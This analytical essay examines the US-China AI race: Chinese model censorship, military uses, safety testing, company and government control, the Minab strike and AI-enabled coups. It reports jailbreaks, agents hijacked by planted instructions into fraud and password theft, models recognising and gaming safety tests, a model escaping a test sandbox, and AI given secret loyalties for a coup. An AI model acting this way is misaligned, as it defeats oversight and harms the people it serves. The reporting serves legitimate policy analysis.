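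In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the questions and the others refused 0–3%, according to CEIAS. When the Chinese models answered, they sometimes disputed the question's premise, left out important facts or made up false ones.

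How closely a Chinese model follows the party line can depend heavily on the language used. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone testing it only in English would have seen little of the censorship that Chinese users encounter. Earlier that year, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

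Tests from the autumn of 2026 indicate that the law does not produce equally obedient models at every company. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases. But Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) found that some Chinese models will criticise the government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and referred to United Nations documentation.

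China can also influence foreign models without leading in AI. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) found that commercial models give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports this pattern in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Developers everywhere train on internet text, and much of the Chinese-language text comes from state-controlled media.

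### What happens when others adapt the models

Because many Chinese models are open-weight, foreign companies can retrain them. People disagree about whether this removes the models' political bias. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups have modified DeepSeek's R1. Some trained it further on factual answers to questions it had avoided, and others edited out the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both methods greatly reduced refusals while preserving most of the model's reasoning ability.

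Distillation may remove censorship too. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of similar prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. The answer from DeepSeek's model was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The new model's answer was that there was evidence that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Both findings could be right, since what passes to a new model depends on its training examples and on the model it started as.

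Refusals are also the easiest form of control to notice. Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project looked for what the party calls guidance, which means choosing and framing information so that readers reach the approved view. They tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models, and found some guidance in all ten. Versions of DeepSeek that developers had supposedly uncensored discussed forbidden subjects but still framed them the party's way. The study is qualitative, so it gives no reliable rate, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence, funded it. Still, it shows that a test that counts only refusals can miss this kind of control.

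The same researchers cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted cheap Chinese models to censor material on human rights or promote a narrower idea of those rights. The developers added these restrictions themselves, and could have done much the same with an open-weight American model.

The reach of this influence depends on who uses the models. Many developers build on them. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face. Ordinary users abroad have shown less interest. The Free Press Journal gives estimates of 171 million downloads for DeepSeek's app in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026. The tests also measure what models answer, not what readers come to believe.

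If Chinese companies built the best model in the world and gave it away, their rivals would have it the same day, which would limit what China could do with a lead. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that Xi Jinping publicly endorsed "open source and openness" in July 2026, and that Alibaba then announced its next model would be open, after keeping the previous one closed. But Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, and a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would be very unlikely to let anyone publish it.

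### From a better model to a stronger military

The public evidence on Chinese military AI is thin, and much of it comes from people who want tighter export controls. Anthropic reports that strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) write of "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout weapons and command, as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American military. The company also says the PLA is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. These reports show what the PLA wants, but not how well the systems work. They also show that the PLA is adopting AI before China has taken the lead, since DeepSeek's models trail American ones.

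A better model helps an army only once it is in service. The time for which the leading country has a capability to itself is roughly:

months alone = lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

Suppose China needs six months to put a new capability into service and the United States needs 12. If China had a seven-month lead in models, it would have the capability in service 13 months before the United States. If the United States had the same lead, it would be only one month ahead of China. These times are invented, but they illustrate why Chhabra warned that slow adoption could waste America's advantage. Anthropic expects a regime to field new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for a software update to existing equipment, but much less plausible for a new weapon.

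Cyberattack comes closest to the scenario Anthropic describes, because the model itself can carry out most of the attack. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to get a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI measured how far behind China was in July 2026, and the table gives the results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

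| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

The simulated network had no one defending it, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see what they could do. So the results compare the models' abilities but do not predict success against a real target. But Kimi K3's one complete attack suggests that it could break into a small, poorly defended company on its own once someone had given it initial access.

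The country that leads in hacking can also use its lead for defence. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. If China led, it could protect its own systems in the same way and keep quiet about the flaws it found in everyone else's. This is the most plausible military harm from a lead of only a few months. It would shrink as others got equally good models and repaired their software, although spies who had broken in during those months might keep their access.

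Drones depend much more on factories. If an air force's strength were simply the number of its drones multiplied by the quality of their software, a country that built half as many drones as its rival would need software twice as good to match it. Because China manufactures so much more than the United States, a Chinese lead in models would add to its existing advantage, while an American lead would partly make up for weaker manufacturing. The United States therefore has reason both to want the lead and to build factories.

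AI could also help commanders plan by sorting intelligence and comparing options faster than staff officers can. This requires sensors, reliable communications and officers who know when to disregard its advice. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has little recent combat experience to check that advice against. The Communist Party, which insists on tight political control of the army, may also hesitate to delegate decisions to software. China has plenty of electricity but lacks the advanced chips it would need to run large numbers of planning or hacking agents.

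The larger fear is that AGI would speed up weapons research so much that all these obstacles would disappear. That forecast depends on how quickly automated research could produce working hardware, and neither the PLA's purchases nor Kimi's scores are much evidence either way.

### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

Amodei and others expect Chinese companies to take risks that American companies are trying to prevent. There is some published evidence for this. Few leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic.

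Tests by outsiders also found weak protection against misuse. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

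CAISI has a political role, and the US commerce secretary used these results to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But British testers have reached similar conclusions. ASPI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking just by asking again, and the joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The larger weakness in the evidence is that few comparisons exist. A former American official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then went unpublished for months.

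All these tests measure whether a model will help a malicious person. They provide much less evidence about loss of control, where Chinese and American models have begun to look alike. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from hardly ever recognising safety tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test in Britain and reached the internet through a configuration flaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The escape caused no direct harm. Claude models had also reached the internet during tests because of a similar mistake.

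An outside firm, Frontier Security, disclosed the Kimi incident, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own cases. Counting known incidents would therefore make American developers look more dangerous, when they may only be more open. A short list of Chinese incidents could mean that few have happened or that companies don't disclose them.

China has binding rules on AI, and for services offered to the public they are stricter in some ways than anything in American law. They require a model to pass an official review before the public can use it, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not, but the review mostly covers political content. It is not clear that a model used only inside a company, like those that attacked Hugging Face, would need this review. Officials can stop a launch, and that power could be valuable if they decided to use it to guard against loss of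 control.

In a sign of wider concern, China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that search for software vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Export rules would not prevent Chinese agencies from using such tools.

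A week later Moonshot took the more unusual step of removing hacking-related material from the data and practice tasks on which it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to preserve general programming skill. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change. This approach suits an open-weight model because adding missing knowledge takes more work than training away refusals, which anyone who downloads the weights can do.

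The precaution had a real but limited effect. It doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That promise is easy to keep while stronger models exist elsewhere, but it would be hard to keep if Moonshot took the lead.

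Chinese developers are behind and short of chips, and in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a team that is behind has more reason to give up safety. Some of the apparent national difference in safety practice may therefore come from trailing. If China led, its companies could do more testing, and American ones might neglect safety to catch up. Beijing's advice against buying H200 chips shows that it will accept slower AI for the sake of another goal, but nobody knows whether it would do the same for safety.

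The claim that Chinese developers take safety less seriously is therefore well supported for misuse and for publishing test results, at least up to mid-2026, but it is still mostly a guess for loss of control. In the original expected-loss example, recklessness alone would make racing the better choice only if a Chinese lead were twice as likely to end in catastrophe as a democratic race. The finding that a model obeys malicious requests 12 times as often does not establish this, because the two figures measure different dangers.

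## Who would control advanced AI if democracies led

A few companies run America's frontier models, and officials can buy, regulate or perhaps commandeer what those companies make. American voters run none of these models, although people who make the race argument treat an American lead as a lead for democracy. How much better an American lead would be than a Chinese one depends partly on who can overrule the companies and officials.

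### Who controls the companies

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives its seven co-founders a majority of the vote on general shareholder matters. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but together they have only 49.9% of the vote on these matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate company of the co-founders holds a single share with the other 50.1%. Each founder has one vote in that company, so any four can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Investors who bought stock in November cannot outvote them, though they spent $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

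However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is a separate body meant to have five trustees, who Anthropic says own none of its stock and are independent of its managers and investors. The founders' share counts in electing the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is also using a stock-exchange exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

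The trust could restrain the founders, but how firmly is unclear. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. That criticism predates the new shares. Fortune reported in October that the trust's power has no end date but that it can still be amended.

Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business, although it owned only about a quarter of the company at the time. Before letting the restructuring go ahead, the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted, among other conditions, that a safety committee of the foundation be able to stop the release of a model.

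Formal powers like these can fail when someone uses them. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him. A trustee at Anthropic who wanted to stop a profitable model would face the same kind of pressure.

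### Should a company head set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, responds to Amodei's call for pacing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf's best argument is about the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that banks face heavy fines over what the supervisors find. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there, while one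 earning the same salary would depend on people with money in Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts until Enron collapsed.

METR's experience partly supports him, since Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of one of its reviews and redacted much of the evidence in another. Amodei's November proposals would legally require evaluators, which answers the complaint that they are voluntary. The evaluators would still need funding the companies do not control, such as a levy that a public agency collects and distributes.

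The usual defence of company control is that only the companies understand the technology. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A prospectus is weak evidence, but there is a reasonable argument for company control. Governments struggle to hire AI researchers, and a regulator who misunderstood training could ban harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Rules based on training compute already miss some of the most capable models.

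Expertise is a reason to consult the companies, but it doesn't give them the right to decide how much danger other people should bear so that they can release a model sooner. Similarly, an engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail without having the right to decide who lives below it. Governments can also acquire their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found weaknesses in both Chinese and American models.

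### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can also try to restrain a government. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on keeping contract limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses a tool it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

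The department had a democratic argument, because it answers to an elected president and Congress, while nobody elected Anthropic. But "lawful" is a loose limit when legislators have not yet written laws for a new technology and officials interpret the existing laws themselves in secret operations.

The Defense Department could have bought another model. Instead, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

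Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had been punishing the company for criticising it. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

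Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the other law as requiring only a reasonable fear of unreliability. The department had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about a refusal during a battle. The dissenting judge wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant.

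For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the military. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

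A court protected an AI company that had criticized the government, but the company still lost its military business over the limits it had set. Other AI companies now know they could lose theirs for setting similar limits.

### The strike on Minab

The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to plan strikes. Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds Maven, became its main contractor after Google's employees protested and Google withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications into one picture. It also identifies which unit is best placed to hit a target and proposes how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role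 in the War on Iran*.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where the attack killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have, although the Trump administration at first blamed Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports, citing Amnesty International's study of satellite images, that the school was once inside the base's perimeter but that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

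How the mistake happened is less certain, because the account comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a military one. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

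It is disputed how much AI is to blame for the school strike. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials point to data that people had failed to update. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets, and no public evidence shows that any AI system picked the school by itself. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the White House rejects this finding.

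The two explanations are more compatible than they appear in this argument. People left a wrong entry in a database, and others failed to catch it because they relied on software for a check it was not built to do. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for such inconsistencies.

Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. As a hypothetical example, if checking a target takes four hours by hand and five minutes with software, checking 1,000 targets takes 4,000 hours by hand but only 83 with software. About ten people could then do in a day what would otherwise take 500, so far fewer people would be in a position to notice signs of civilians, such as a playground in a photograph.

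Democratic oversight has been slow. In March, more than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators asked about AI's role in the Minab school strike. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold back the findings until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It expanded Maven, the AI system, without waiting for the findings, and was already moving to give it permanent funding three weeks after the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

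Amodei, who heads the company that makes Claude, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Voters elected a new Congress without the Pentagon's findings.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Minab was a mistake, not an attempt to seize power, but the same reduction in staff could help someone who wanted to seize it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, explains how. Someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, just as a dictator does to keep it, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that need. The person seizing power might be a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

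They describe three ways a coup could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they seem to serve the army or the government until the coup. If those systems also design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone could respond. Plotters would not have to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

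A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If an illegal order needs the cooperation of *n* people, and each would independently refuse with probability *p*, the chance that all of them obey is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, 100 people would all obey only 0.6% of the time, while five would all obey 77% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what others do. One refusal also seldom stops a coup. Still, plotters are much safer when they need few people.

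Copies of one AI model would tend to make the same choice, so a thousand of them might in effect make a single decision. If developers trained the model to refuse illegal orders reliably, it could be a stronger barrier to those orders than any human army. But anyone who could retrain the model could remove that barrier in every copy at once.

The Pentagon dispute is awkward because a model that refuses some orders is one of the best protections against a coup, yet the appeals court accepted that such refusals can make a model a risk to the military. The department's concern is also reasonable, because an army that depends on software its supplier can change is vulnerable to that supplier. Congress could address both concerns by writing the limits into law, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary could change them alone. Outside auditors would then have to check that the model followed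 those limits and nothing else.

### Whether racing makes it worse

A race encourages secrecy, which makes each of these routes easier. When a project is secret, fewer people can look for a hidden loyalty, and the public cannot object to a system it has never heard of. A government in a hurry might also merge the leading companies into one project. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to build superintelligence in a government project of this kind. A single project might be easier to protect from spies, but its leaders would have no domestic rival.

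Who controls advanced AI depends less on how fast it is developed than on how centralised its development is. Several companies racing in public might keep power more evenly spread than one slow, secret programme. A slowdown also needs a regulator who can block training, and a president could abuse that power to stop critics' models while exempting allies' models. Spreading the most capable AI widely has risks as well. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once many people have hacking tools as good as Anthropic's, a small group could disrupt a country at a critical moment without overwhelming force.

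Even a small difference in the risk of abuse could determine whether racing is better than slowing down. In the expected-loss formula, *d* is the badness of a democratic lead that ends in an abuse of power. When the example gave a rival-led world a badness of 0.6, racing stayed better until *d* passed 0.36, but that assumed *d* was the same whether or not the democracies raced. If *d* is 0.05 when they slow down, racing stops being better once it raises *d* to about 0.07. If a permanent dictatorship has a badness of 0.9, that is an increase in the chance of one from about 5.6% to 7.8%. Nobody can estimate such chances closely enough to know whether racing would raise them that much, or whether the regulator needed for a slowdown would raise them by a similar amount.

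### Courts, elections, the press and rival firms

The United States has checks on power that China lacks. Anthropic brought two cases against the government and won one. It went on criticising officials, and two months after losing the other case it completed a record share sale. When Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators in October 2020, they halted the share sale of his company, Ant Group, within days. Bloomberg published the contents of an inquiry that the Pentagon was withholding. State and local officials run American elections, so a president cannot cancel them with one order. No American AI company is far enough ahead to prevent the others from exposing or resisting it.

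These defences would probably hold against a moderately better model. They would be less likely to hold against superintelligence, because most of them depend on people who can refuse orders or talk to reporters. A court order works only if officials carry it out, and an agency staffed by AI might obey the president instead. Bloomberg's account of Minab came from people who had seen the investigation. If AI systems did the investigating, reporters would have fewer people to ask, though a law giving outsiders access to the systems' records could make up for that.

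Courts may also act too slowly. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the government's order, which is about as long as the US lead over China. During a rapid acceleration, a leader could do a great deal in that time that no court could reverse. Rival companies might react faster, but only if they had models of similar strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead lets the leader be careful, but a company far ahead would also be the hardest to stop if its owners or its government abused that lead.

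Defences against a coup are strongest now, while people still do most of the work. Davidson and his co-authors recommend adding protections before governments hand important jobs to AI. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. For instance, a legislature could use the same models as the president to check on the executive.

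### What other countries have at stake

American elections offer little protection to people outside the United States. Iranians could not vote against the American officials who ordered the strikes on Iran. A government's respect for its own citizens' rights does not determine whether it attacks other countries. The political system of the country leading in AI is therefore only a partial guide to how it would treat third countries, which is what matters most to them.

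They also have little say over the pace of development. Kumari warns that if Washington and Beijing see AI mainly as a contest, other countries may have to live with systems shaped by decisions they took no part in. She cites a White House estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's compute. Under the November rule on chips, for example, a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may now need an American licence because of what Chinese companies might do with its chips.

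Third countries would share fully in a global catastrophe but would get only part of the benefit of an American lead. In the original expected-loss example, slowing down was better if the badness of a Chinese lead was below about 0.38. A Brazilian might well put it lower, while many people in Taiwan would put it far higher. These countries therefore want different things, and some autocracies may prefer a Chinese lead because it would help them stay in power.

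Many countries would benefit from a choice of suppliers. Kumari cites figures from the measurement company Larridin, which suggest that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. A country that can download such a model depends less on either superpower, though it still needs chips to run the model. If the United States or China gained a decisive lead, these countries would have less bargaining power.

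Amodei lists a global standards body as one form of international cooperation. It could give other countries a formal voice, but he places it in the last stage of his plan, after American companies and their allies have agreed on rules among themselves. Countries that joined would be negotiating over limits others had already written.

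## What governments and the public have said and done

A mutual slowdown requires the US and Chinese governments to each be willing to hold back if the other does. Outsiders have to infer that willingness from what leaders say, sign and pay for, and leaders often have reason to mislead.

A president who would accept a good agreement might still say in public that he will never slow down, either to get better terms or to please voters. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of presidents who would refuse any agreement talk this way, and so do 60% of those who would accept one. Hearing such a speech should then raise a 50% estimate that the president would refuse to only 60%. A speech is weak evidence whenever both kinds of leader have reason to give it. An action that requires a sacrifice, such as giving up chips or admitting inspectors, is better evidence.

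### Washington's position

Within two days, President Trump had rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also called the campaign a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

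Later that month, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the US lead at one to two years and said that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Most measurements give a much shorter lead, as did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. If Trump were right, the United States would have about as much room to slow down as Amodei wants, but Trump wants to keep the lead rather than use part of it for safety, as Amodei would.

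In August 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels and none was improving itself fast enough to leave the others behind. These conditions make a sudden loss of control less likely, but they also make falling a few months behind less frightening. He wrote this before AI had visibly begun to speed up AI research.

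In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's talks with China, said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November he said there was "no turning back" and described the American laboratories as "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*).

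The idea of a shield is reasonable for cyberattacks, since Mozilla used an American model to find and fix flaws in its own software. But a shield does not protect against the laboratories' own agents, which attacked Hugging Face without help from China.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). On the same day, Fox News reported that he had said both he and Xi wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The two remarks are compatible if he would accept national rules but reject international ones.

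Members of Congress called for new rules in September, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction in the not-too-distant future. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, asked how many more warnings her colleagues needed. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Democrats won the November midterm elections, but Trump could veto a pause. Amodei also wants legislation but opposes a pause.

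### Beijing's reply

China's government took Amodei's essay as an attack. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for preserving an American monopoly. Amodei had given them some grounds for this by asking for China's cooperation and for tighter limits on its chips in the same essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that Beijing would naturally wonder what such cooperation was supposed to look like.

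Neither Guo nor the Global Times called fears of losing control of AI unfounded, and the newspaper argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely. But they did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, the most important question the essay raised for them.

China's security officials have their own version of the race argument. That same weekend Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political and ideological security. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, which endangered China's infrastructure. This fear could lead a government to seek an agreement limiting such models or to build better ones.

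Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control. In the summer he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure this. At the White House in September he said China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He did not call for slower development. His government controls what Chinese models tell people about politics, so "human control" may partly mean control by the Communist Party.

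Trump has described China's position in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, he said, "They want to stop our progress", apparently meaning the Chinese. Xi's published remarks don't support either description.

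### Whether China is trying to build AGI

If Beijing mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy, an American slowdown would be less likely to give it the lead in AGI. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials, thinks that is Beijing's main aim. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American approach, which expects a general model to become godlike one day, to a Daoist search for immortality. China instead follows an "AI plus" path, building specialised systems that bring practical returns.

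Di still wants China to compete fiercely. He recommends state subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. In her introduction to the English translation, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies agrees that the leadership has so far seemed to prefer practical uses. But she calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems no less messianic than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

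Official targets mostly fit Di's account. In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models some way behind the best. A 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is a goal of leadership but does not depend on AGI.

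China's companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main objective in February 2025 and set out a path to superintelligence that September. Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, a small fraction of what private investors put into American AI. Alibaba is only one company, but no Chinese company appears to be spending on the American scale.

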